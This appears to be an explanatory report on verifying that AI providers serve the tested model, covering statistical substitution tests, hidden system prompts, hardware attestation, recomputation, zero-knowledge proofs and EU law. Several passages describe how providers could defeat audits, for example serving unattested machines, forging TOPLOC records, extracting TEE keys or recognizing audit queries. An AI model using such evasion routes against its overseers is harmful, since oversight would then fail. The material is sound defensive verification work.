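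ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. For four prompts with ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, ω² is 0.02. For ranks of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, it is 0.78, well above the usual 5% threshold of about 0.46. An endpoint with such ranks repeatedly gives answers that are unusual for the reference model.

The rank test reliably detected hidden instructions meant to remove a model's safeguards, but mostly missed weights rounded to 8 bits. It was less likely than the MMD test to flag a model because of formatting alone. For example, one company's service left out the space at the start of every answer from a Mistral model, and the MMD test flagged the service every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test flagged it only 21% of the time.

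### Looking for unusually unlikely answers

A company may send only some requests to a cheaper model, which makes the substitution harder to detect. Honest companies also run the same model with different settings, usually without publishing them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test designed to ignore such settings and find individual answers that the claimed model would hardly ever give.

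The test uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability under the reference model. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9. Each answer gets this score:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the reference model's surprisal at that point. An ordinary answer has a z near 0, while a z above 3 means the answer is very unlikely for the reference model.

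The test then corrects for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. The software calculates the scores at 151 temperatures and keeps the temperature at which they add up to nearly zero. This removes much of the shift that a provider's settings cause across all answers, while an answer from another model should still stand out. Finally, the software counts the answers with a z above 3.

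To set the limit for this count, Mei and colleagues ran the reference model in 16 to 19 configurations that an honest provider might use, such as different temperatures, repetition penalties and a default system prompt. For each, they found the count that honest samples exceeded at most 5% of the time, then used the highest count as the limit. The limits ranged from five to eight answers out of 200.

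The evaluation used 143,955 answers from services that offered two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, or possible substitutes for them. On 26 endpoints classified as honest, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 0.069. Power was measured by mixing answers from substitutes with answers from the claimed model. When 10% of 200 requests went to the substitute, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. The MMD and rank tests, adapted to allow for the same range of honest configurations, had zero power in the main comparisons with short answers.

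The three weaker settings all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the claimed model's previous release. In one of them, which used long answers from the developer's own platform, the test's power was at most 0.07 even when a quarter of the answers came from the older release. A test that is good at detecting an unrelated cheap model may therefore miss a provider that sends some requests to the claimed model's previous release.

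The low false-alarm rate also depends on which endpoints count as ordinary. The 26 ordinary endpoints exclude ten that ignored the requested temperature, used weights rounded to about 4 bits, or documented adding a system prompt. API-TAIL flagged one endpoint with its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long answers.

### Choices of tool and hidden instructions

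A model that can use tools also picks some more often than others. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these preferences to compare models. In one task, the user asks the model to schedule a team meeting using one of four calendar tools, which have different names but identical descriptions. A tester runs 20 such tasks 50 times each on every endpoint, with the tools in random order, and records how often each tool is picked.

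The test again uses the MMD, with a kernel equal to 1 if two choices come from the same task and name the same tool, and 0 otherwise. For each task, the result is then proportional to:

Σ(pⱼ − qⱼ)²

Here pⱼ and qⱼ are the shares of runs in which the two endpoints picked tool j. If one endpoint picks the first of two tools 80% of the time and the other picks it 50% of the time, the sum is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The tester adds up the results for all tasks, then runs a permutation test.

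AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models. The text-based MMD and rank tests did too, so this result alone is no reason to prefer tool choices over text. The methods gave different results when Wang and colleagues added a system prompt to a model without changing its weights.

Researchers tested five models with three system prompts each: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant.", and a longer customer-service instruction. The model itself was unchanged in all 15 cases, so any claim that it had changed would be false.

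| Test | False accusations in 15 cases |
|---|---|
| MMD test on text | 10 (67%) |
| Rank test | 8 (53%) |
| AgentProv | 1 (7%) |

Even the single space led the MMD test to report a different model in three of the five cases. Testers who relied on it could accuse an honest provider of swapping the model when the provider had only added a harmless instruction. This is a practical risk. Wang and colleagues examined 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers. At 44% of them, the number of tokens recorded for a message did not match the model's official format, and some had hidden system prompts.

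Hidden instructions can cause AgentProv to report a substitution that did not happen. This occurred in two of six cases when the researchers added instructions for a typical AI agent. AgentProv is also weaker when a provider mixes models. In a test with GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, it no longer detected the substitution once GPT-4o handled half of the requests.

An alarm caused by a system prompt is misleading if the regulator only wants to know whether people in Kenya get the same weights as people in Britain. It is useful for checking whether they get the same product, because a hidden instruction is a real difference and may affect safety. Comparing both the text and the tool choices can help to distinguish an added instruction from a different model. If the text differs but the tool choices match, an added instruction is the more likely explanation, although not the only one.

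Bills can provide another clue, because API providers usually charge for every token the model reads. Parikh found that a one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens with Grok 4.7 and 12 with GPT-4o. The number of extra tokens was the same for every message, which suggests a fixed hidden text. A tester could send the same question from two countries and compare the number of tokens billed. Equal numbers would not rule out different instructions, since two texts can have the same length. Five models in Parikh's study could also give the current date, although the bills included no charge for any text that contained it.

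### Comparing two countries without the weights

The rank test and API-TAIL compare an endpoint with a reference model that the tester runs, so they need open weights. The MMD test and AgentProv need only two sets of answers, so a tester can use them to compare a closed model's French and Brazilian endpoints.

Matching answers from France and Brazil would suggest that both countries receive the same version, but a safety institute could have tested a different one. To rule this out, the regulator would need to compare the answers with those the institute kept from its original test, or with answers from an endpoint that the regulator trusts to serve the tested version.

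Researchers have already used trusted endpoints in this way. Wang and colleagues treated OpenAI's API as the reference for nine closed models. Using AgentProv, they distinguished all 36 pairs of these models and found that each model matched the version sold through OpenRouter. *KBF* (2026) describes a method that takes its reference from a fixed endpoint instead of the weights, and reports an evaluation on 16 commercial endpoints.

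Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens as well as the text. These numbers reveal much more than a single answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent the letter "x", asked for one token in return and averaged the log-probability of each token. The difference between two endpoints is:

S = (1/n) Σ|āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

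Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i at the two endpoints, and n is the number of tokens. A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain. Checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. However, only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that the researchers could reach returned log-probabilities.

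*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model without log-probabilities. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time. For some prompts, which the paper calls border inputs, the top two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model switches between them. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one of the two still appears.

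Suppose a prompt makes two tokens equally likely and a tester sends it n times from each of two countries. If both countries receive the same model, the probability that either set of answers lacks one of the tokens is at most 4 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 50% for three requests per country and 0.4% for ten. If one country's version always gives the same token, a tester sending ten requests per country would miss the difference only if the other version gave that token all ten times, which has a probability of 0.1%. Using several border inputs makes the comparison more reliable.

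The researchers found border inputs for 78% of 131 endpoints, including some that required extra reasoning tokens. But they designed the method to compare one endpoint with itself over time. Comparing endpoints in two countries is more complicated because the ties depend partly on how machines round numbers and how busy they are. Two companies that offer the same model share some border inputs but not all, so servers in Paris and São Paulo could give different results even with the same weights.

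A change of hardware has already caused such an alarm. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared fingerprints based on 800 short requests. In December 2025, their system flagged a change at a company called Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed. To allow for hardware differences, a tester could first measure how much answers differ between two data centres known to run the same version, then look for a larger difference between countries.

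Parikh's audit illustrates how often small differences occur. It compared 96 endpoints with other companies' endpoints for the same model and flagged 22 as different. By another method, 18 of those 22 still appeared to be the claimed model. Some differed in whether the model reasoned before answering, which a provider can switch on or off without changing the weights.

Testers also have to make sure that their test compares what two different countries receive. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reports no detectable difference between five cities in how often attacks on safeguards succeeded. But the researchers reached three of the four models through a gateway that may not have passed the city on to the model's provider. *HACO* (2026) documents global endpoints at some cloud services, which may also send requests from Berlin and Mumbai to the same machine. Matching answers would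 then be no evidence about servers elsewhere.

### Identifying a closed model

Instead of asking whether two endpoints are the same, a tester can ask which known model an endpoint most resembles. Parikh collected one-word answers from 94 models, including closed ones, to prompts such as "Name a sound" and "Name a poet". The method compares an unknown endpoint's answers with each model's record and gives every model a score:

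Score = Σ log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

Here n is the number of times the model gave the same answer in the past, N is the number of times Parikh asked it that question, and V is roughly the number of different answers across all models. Suppose one model answered "petrichor" in six of eight attempts, another in none of eight, and V is 20. The fractions are 0.61 and 0.01, so a single "petrichor" favours the first model by 61 to 1. The added 0.1 keeps a single answer that a model has not given before from ruling it out.

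With 40 answers, the method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time. Adding a system prompt reduced accuracy by 6 to 16 points in a smaller test. The audit of 96 endpoints cost $7.20 and found that 92 matched the open model they advertised. One endpoint advertised as Llama 4 Maverick was running Google's Gemma 4. It gave its name as Gemma 4 and charged for the number of tokens that Gemma 4 would use. Another mismatch probably came from a reasoning setting, and two remain unexplained.

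*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a similar method called IRIS, which prompts models to make random choices, such as coin flips and digits. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. IRIS can also estimate what share of requests a provider sends to a substitute model, as long as it has a record of that substitute.

These methods suit a regulator who suspects that a country is getting a smaller or older model under the flagship's name. They are much less useful for finding a retuned version, because they pick the closest model on a list and a retuned model usually resembles its parent. For example, the company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not said what it is based on. In Parikh's data, Palmyra's closest match is Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, and vice versa. This suggests a common origin but does not prove it.

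### Would a light regional retuning show up?

Whether a test can detect retuning from a model's answers depends on how strongly the company retunes the model and whether it uses an adapter. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples. After 42 training steps, the MMD test detected the change more than half the time. It did so even when they trained the model on computer code and tested it on Wikipedia passages, so testers do not always need to know what the retuning was about.

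To compare methods on smaller changes, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. They measured accuracy as an AUC, the probability that a pair of different models gets a higher difference score than a pair of identical ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 overall, and the MMD test scored 0.670. In the later study, the border-input method detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

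Adapters were harder to detect than ordinary fine-tuning with every method in the log-probability study. After 256 training steps, an adapter had changed one model's effective weights about 1/250 as much as ordinary fine-tuning. But the researchers had deliberately used very gentle training. Zhu and colleagues trained adapters on 500 examples with a learning rate 100 times as high, which made each training step larger. Their rank test detected the change within the first pass through the examples.

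| Method | Can it test closed models? | Evidence on retuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMD on text | Yes, against another endpoint | Detects moderate fine-tuning, often misses small changes |
| Rank test | No | Detected adapters trained on 500 examples |
| API-TAIL | No | Not tested on retuning; weak against the previous release |
| AgentProv | Yes, against a trusted endpoint | Distinguished heavily retuned models from their parents |
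| Log-probabilities | Only if the API returns them | Detects one step of ordinary fine-tuning; light adapters are hard |
| Border inputs | Yes, if the tester can find some | AUC of 0.87 after one step of fine-tuning |
| One-word answers | Yes, if the model is on the list | Would probably name the parent model |

API-TAIL may be especially unsuitable for this purpose because it looks for a minority of strange answers and corrects for shifts that affect all answers. A regional retuning would probably shift every answer a little, and the correction could hide part of that shift. AgentProv tested Hermes, a family of models that one developer trained in a similar way from different parents. Each Hermes model's tool choices were closer to its parent's than to those of the other Hermes models. The test still told them apart, but a lighter retuning might leave tool choices almost unchanged.

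For a closed model, the best first choice is therefore log-probability tracking where the API allows it, and border inputs otherwise. Both methods also react to hardware, so a tester would need to follow up an alarm with the MMD test or AgentProv. Testers could probably detect retuning that changed refusals as much as in Hawkins and colleagues' experiments, but none of these studies tested that directly or compared two official regional versions of a closed model.

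Tests that use everyday questions can also miss differences that appear only on certain subjects, like those between Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. A test based on questions about fruit, poets and calendar tools could find a perfect match between a country's version and the global one, even if the country's version blocks all criticism of that country's government. Testers should also compare answers to sensitive requests in the local language, using the same statistics. A provider might also recognize audit queries and handle them differently.

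## Proving which weights are running from inside the data centre

Comparing answers can show that two endpoints differ, but a match doesn't prove that they run the same weights. A cooperating provider can offer more direct evidence. The main tool is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that shields a computation from the machine's owner and can attest to it. The goal is a chain of evidence linking the file a safety institute tested to the answer on a user's phone.

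### From the tested file to a signed answer

A TEE works like a small locked computer inside a larger one. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory, so the data centre's staff can't read or change it by ordinary means. At startup, the processor also calculates a hash of the software it loads, called a measurement. Anyone outside can then request an attestation, which Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write as:

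σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

To produce an attestation, the processor uses a secret key protected by the hardware to sign a hash of the loaded software and a nonce, a random number the verifier has just chosen. The nonce prevents the provider from reusing an old attestation. The verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compares the hash with that of the approved software.

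This covers the software but not the weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how to add them. The approved software calculates the hash of the weights as it loads them and includes the hash in the attestation. Anyone can read the software's source code to confirm that it reports the correct hash, so the weights can stay secret.

A complete chain needs a safety test as well. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, a separate project with a similar name, designed one with three stages:

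1. **Preparation.** If the full model is too large for the TEE, the provider sends it in encrypted. The TEE makes a smaller copy by rounding the weights, then publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the original and the copy.
2. **Audit.** The provider loads the model into a TEE and the auditor loads the test, both encrypted, so neither can see the other's material. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model and the test. This statement goes into a public log.
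3. **Use.** A new TEE downloads the earlier statements and loads the model, but shuts down if the model's hash is wrong. It then answers users' encrypted prompts and signs each answer.

The signature on an answer covers four things:

Sign(Hash(M), p, x, R)

M is the model, p the prompt, x the answer and R the audit result. When someone in Nairobi asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, an app on their phone could check that p is the question they typed and x is the text on the screen. It could also look up the model's hash in the log to find the result of the test in London.

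### What it costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE. The enclaves had no access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run large models. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with its weights rounded to 4 bits, and ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summaries and toxic conversations.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Correct on general knowledge | Toxic answers |
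|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded model in a TEE, no GPU | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Rounded model without a TEE or GPU | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| 16-bit model on a GPU, no TEE | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The TEE version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU version. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost of running without a GPU or a TEE, so most of the extra cost came from the lack of a GPU. The TEE itself roughly doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPU support could reduce the total overhead to about five times.

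Newer hardware has done better. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, used a TEE that spans an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Their attestations added less than 1% to the running time, and they cite benchmarks in which the TEE's own overhead was below 7%.

KNOX is a test environment for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email. It hashes the model's weights once per run, then signs a hash that combines the weights, each input and each output. To save time, the hardware makes only one attestation, which takes about 4 milliseconds and certifies a signing key inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). Each later signature with that key takes about 0.1 milliseconds.

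KNOX also records every action the agent takes or attempts, and links the records in a hash chain:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ seqᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

H is the hash function, mᵢ is the hash of record i, seqᵢ is its position, and ‖ joins the values. Deleting or reordering a record changes every later value, including the final one, which the hardware signs. Regulators in several countries can check the same records without trusting one another or the company.

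The agents in these tests ran on models with 8 to 14 billion weights. Neither prototype came close to the size of a flagship model, which has to be spread over many GPUs.

### Where the chain can break

An attestation covers only the machine that produced it. A provider could run the tested model on attested machines for inspectors and curious users, and serve everyone else in Kenya a different version from unattested ones. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) compares verification schemes partly by whether a provider could defeat them this way.

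The best protection is an app that refuses to send a prompt to any machine without a valid attestation. A regulator could also collect signed answers from random users in the country. If a share f of answers comes from unattested machines, the probability that n checks include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of answers come from unattested machines, a regulator who checks 300 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the provider can't predict which answers the regulator will check.

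Filters and hidden instructions can also change the answers users see without changing the weights. A provider could run the tested weights but add a system prompt for Kenyan users before the question reaches the TEE. The signed record would expose this if it contained the full prompt and the app compared that prompt with what the user had typed. A filter that rewrote the answer afterwards would likewise leave a mismatch between the signed text and the text on the user's screen. But if a filter refuses a question before it reaches the TEE, the user gets an unsigned refusal that proves nothing about the model.

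Signatures alone may also prove much less than users assume. *AEX* (2026) proposes a scheme for signing the link between an API request and its answer, but states that this doesn't prove which weights produced the answer or rule out hidden prompts and policy systems.

Compressed copies cause the opposite problem, a false alarm, because rounding the weights changes their hash. The preparation stage partly solves this by proving that the compressed file came from the original. It doesn't prove that the two are equally safe, because a badly damaged copy would get the same kind of proof. When Schnabl and colleagues rounded the weights to 2 bits, the model gave unusable answers much more often. The 4-bit copy's rate of toxic answers was close to the 16-bit model's, but 500 prompts produced only 12 such answers from one and 13 from the other, too few to rule out a difference in safety. A regulator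 should still run a short safety test on the copy.

The hardware can also fail, because anyone who extracts a processor's secret key can sign false attestations. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted such keys from Intel machines using a device placed between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000.

KNOX does not cover attacks that need physical access to the machine. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that its guarantees would apply only after manufacturers have added defences against physical attacks on memory. This is a serious limitation for a regulator, because the company under inspection may own the machines and can open them at any time. Running the model on another company's cloud would make tampering harder, since the two companies would have to cooperate. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating an audit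 on hardware from several manufacturers, so that a forger would have to break the security of each one. However, each additional type of TEE gives attackers another chance to steal the weights.

### What the measurement has to cover

An attestation has to cover the whole serving stack, not only the weights, to prove that users in a country get the tested product.

| Part of the product | What to measure |
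|---|---|
| Account and location check | The rules that decide who gets which functions |
| Routing | The routing software and the hashes of all models it can use, including fallbacks |
| Hidden instructions | The exact text for each country |
| Input and output filters | The filters' weights and the scores at which they block a request |
| Weights and numerical settings | The main file, adapters, steering vectors, rounding and randomness |
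| Tools | The tools' software, with a record of the search results the model received |

Researchers have built or designed several of these components. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how to put a filter inside the measured software. The agent can reach its model only through a relay in the TEE, and the relay filters every input, tool call and output. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) extends attestation to API routers, which pass requests on to AI providers.

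*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design for a funding agency that uses AI to score applications. Each score would come with a signed record of the model, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the application. An outside auditor could confirm that the agency used the declared version of each, but not that the score was fair.

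Even a careful design can leave small gaps. KNOX, for instance, sets limits for each prompt on which operations an agent's software may perform. Its hardware attestation covers the system's state at launch, so it can't directly prove that the software later installed those limits. Duddu and colleagues propose including the limits in the attestation's measurement.

Frequent updates make it harder to verify the full system. If a company changes one line of its system prompt, the hash changes, and the regulator has to decide whether to require a new safety test. Separate hashes for the weights, filters and instructions would at least show which part had changed.

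### Recomputing a sample of answers

Someone with a trusted copy of the model can check a provider's answers by running them through that copy. The results rarely match exactly, because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness switched off and produced 80 different texts.

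Their method measures whether each difference is small enough to be a rounding error. Models often choose a token by giving every candidate a score, adding random noise and picking the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, the number from which software generates its random values, they get the same noise. The checker then calculates:

gap = (ℓᵥ + T × gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T × g꜀)

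Here ℓ is a token's score, g is its noise and T is the temperature. The letter v marks the token the trusted copy would pick, and c marks the one the provider returned. If the trusted copy gives "bleach" a total of 6.7, "ammonia" 6.6 and "vinegar" 3.1, an answer of "ammonia" has a gap of 0.1, which rounding could explain. An answer of "vinegar" has a gap of 3.6, which is suspicious.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. The method detected weights rounded to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Checking a text is also typically three to five times as fast as generating it, because the trusted copy can process the finished text all at once.

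Recomputing can catch faults that a hash would miss, such as bugs in the software that picks tokens, which leave the weight file and therefore its hash unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and stopped its service from picking the most likely tokens. Some users who wrote in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

If the provider doesn't share its seed, a tester can set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise. But a dishonest provider could then serve the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

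*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks the model's internal calculations instead of its choice of words. For every 32 new tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest values from the model's last layer in a 258-byte record. The checker recalculates these values and counts how many differ substantially. In honest runs on different GPUs and software, at most 28 of the 128 differed that much, so the researchers set the limit at 38.

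TOPLOC could also detect hidden instructions. When the researchers told a model to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty, at least 74 of the 128 values were wrong. A short instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67 wrong values. TOPLOC might therefore also detect a political instruction added to a regional version. However, Ong and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt and light fine-tuning are much harder to detect. A provider could also write the answer with a cheaper model, then run the text through the right model to produce a valid record.

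DiFR and TOPLOC need the weights. For a closed model, the trusted copy could be run by a regulator in a data centre that the regulator and the company both trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses such centres for treaties between governments and calls the need for shared trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

### Zero-knowledge proofs

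A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. The checker doesn't need a copy of the model or have to trust a chip manufacturer. These proofs are difficult to use because they require a lot of computation.

An early system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove a single step of Llama-2-13B, according to Karvonen and colleagues. At one step per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. Ong and colleagues list the 803 seconds as the time to check a proof rather than make one. This is probably a mistake, because *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof for the smaller Llama-2-7B and only 2.4 seconds to check it.

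Newer systems prove many tokens together, which makes the old estimates misleading. With *Sable* (2026), a cryptographic proof covering about 4,000 tokens costs 6.4 cents and takes about a minute and a half on one GPU. Making the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Only 16 of those tokens were in the answer, so the ratio could differ for long answers. At that price, proofs for the 300 checks in the earlier example would cost about $19, although proofs for a flagship model would cost more.

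Without a GPU, proofs are still slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports a rate of about 57 tokens a minute for a model with only 0.27 billion weights.

Proving only a random sample of answers keeps the extra computation manageable. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model. With each answer, it sends a commitment, which is a code that fixes the details of the calculation without revealing them. An auditor later picks answers at random, and the provider has to prove that its calculations for them were close enough to the model's. The provider stores about 1 KB per token until the period for requesting an audit ends. If a proof takes 50 times as much computation as an answer, proving one answer in 1,000 adds about 5% to the provider's total computation.

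*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes checking only a random path through the model's calculation. Committing to the calculation takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking the proof takes 12. The proof is much larger, at about 3.4 MB. It also includes some of the model's weights, so a company that wants to keep them secret would have to limit how many proofs it gives out.

### Which methods are in use

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors in a data centre could hash the weights on the serving machines and follow a request through the system. But the provider could load a different model after the inspectors leave. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and employees may know about versions that inspectors haven't thought to look for.

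| Method | Who needs the weights | Extra cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation from a TEE | The provider | Under 8% in tests on recent hardware | In commercial use |
| Recomputing answers | The provider and the checker | A fast second run of each sampled answer | Ready for open models |
| Cryptographic proofs | The provider | 41 to 50 times the cost of each proved answer with *Sable* | Research |
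| On-site inspection | The provider, with access for inspectors | Staff time and disruption | Possible now, but limited to the visit |

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which since 2024 has handled requests too demanding for an iPhone, is the best-known use of attestation for AI. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it, and Apple lets outside researchers inspect that software. The phone checks the server before sending anything, so users don't have to. However, Apple designed the system to protect privacy, and it doesn't link each answer to a safety test result.

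Microsoft's confidential AI service on Azure is closer to what a regulator would need. According to Bicakci, it runs a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt. Bicakci also notes that Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference. But no major chatbot appears to give ordinary users a signed hash of the weights behind each answer.

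Recomputing has had some practical use. Karvonen and colleagues tried it on several companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. Prime Intellect, which developed TOPLOC, used it in 2025 to check work from outside contributors' computers while training the model INTELLECT-2.

### Where the machines are

A chip can help to prove its location by replying to servers in known places. Nothing travels through optical fibre faster than about 200 km per millisecond, so the time t between a question and its reply limits the distance:

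distance ≤ 200 km × t / 2

If a server in Frankfurt gets a reply from a chip in 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. It can't be in Virginia, because a reply from there would take at least 65 milliseconds. Congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

The chip signs its replies with a secret key to show which chip is answering. Someone who extracts the key could put it in a machine in Frankfurt, which would answer in the chip's place, and move the chip anywhere. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem, and expect that location checks would need chips with better protection against tampering. Alternatively, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras.

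Even a perfect location check wouldn't show where the chip's users are, because the chip may receive every request from the provider's routing software, with no independent evidence of the user's location. The check can confirm that an Emirati hospital's data stays in the country, but not that Emiratis get a particular version. To confirm that, a regulator would need signed answers collected by users in the country, or an attestation that covers the routing rules.

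### Finding out how two models differ

A mismatch between two hashes doesn't show whether the difference matters. Researchers can investigate that with model diffing, which compares what happens inside the two models. They have used it mainly to compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, and a retuned regional version is most likely related to the global model in the same way.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the method to models from different developers. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns to describe the internal calculations of two models with one shared list of features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or an attitude. One way to measure whether feature i belongs mainly to model A is:

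Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

Here ‖dᵢᴬ‖ and ‖dᵢᴮ‖ measure how strongly the crosscoder uses the feature to reconstruct each model's calculations. A value near 1 means the feature belongs almost entirely to A, near 0 means it belongs to B, and 0.5 means the two models share it equally.

An ordinary crosscoder tends to find shared features, because those help it describe both models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model alone. They trained the modified crosscoder on 100 million pairs of matching calculations from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

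One feature found only in Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening or weakening it changed how much the model censored sensitive subjects and repeated the party's narratives. Strengthening Llama's feature for American exceptionalism made the model assert American superiority, but weakening it had no clear effect. The ordinary crosscoder found only one broad version of the Chinese feature and didn't find the American one.

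The researchers hadn't told the software to look for politics. This could be valuable to an inspector, because a test with prepared questions finds only the differences its designers thought of. But in an artificial example with known answers, the new version produced more false alarms and also found more real differences. An inspector would have to confirm each suspicious feature by changing its strength and testing how the model's answers change.

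Llama and Qwen come from different companies and were trained differently, so they probably differ more than two regional versions of ChatGPT would. Light retuning might only change how often the model uses existing features, which a search for features that exist in just one model could miss. The inspector would also need access to the internals of both versions. A company might allow this inside a TEE that releases only the list of differences, but neither *Attestable Audits* nor KNOX has tried it. Model diffing would also find nothing between two versions that share the same weights, as Fable and Mythos do.

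## What regulators may demand and how an inspection would run

Comparing two models' internals, hashing a weight file on the machine that runs it and getting an attestation from a company's servers all require the company's cooperation. If it refuses, a regulator needs the legal power to compel it. The EU, China and the United States all have rules for AI models, but none appears to expressly require a provider to prove that the version it tested is the version it serves. The EU comes closest, because its officials can demand access to a model's weights and to the machines that run it.

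### What the EU attaches to a model

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce these duties. The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

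Providers must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request, with some exemptions for open models. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali*, 2025) commits them to update the documentation for new versions of the same model and to keep the old documentation until 10 years after the model's release. An inspector in 2030 could therefore look up what a company recorded about the version it sold in 2026.

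The Code's documentation form also has a line for evidence of the model's authenticity. A company that distributes the weights can give a hash, and one that offers the model online can give a web address. The address is weak evidence, because a provider can change the model behind it at any time.

Signatories whose models pose a systemic risk also send the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the versions on the market and how their safeguards differ. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, they must complete a full risk assessment before release, but they need not repeat earlier work that is "still appropriate". If a company argues that its global assessment still covers a version retuned for Poland, Hawkins and colleagues' results are a good reason to reject that argument unless the company has tested the retuned version's refusals. The chapter covers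 models rather than whole products, but signatories accept that they should consider the software around a model as far as they can foresee it.

The rules for modified models depend on who makes the change. If the original provider retunes its own model, it is legally still the same model, according to law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025). If another company retunes it, that company becomes the provider of a new model only if the retuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains.

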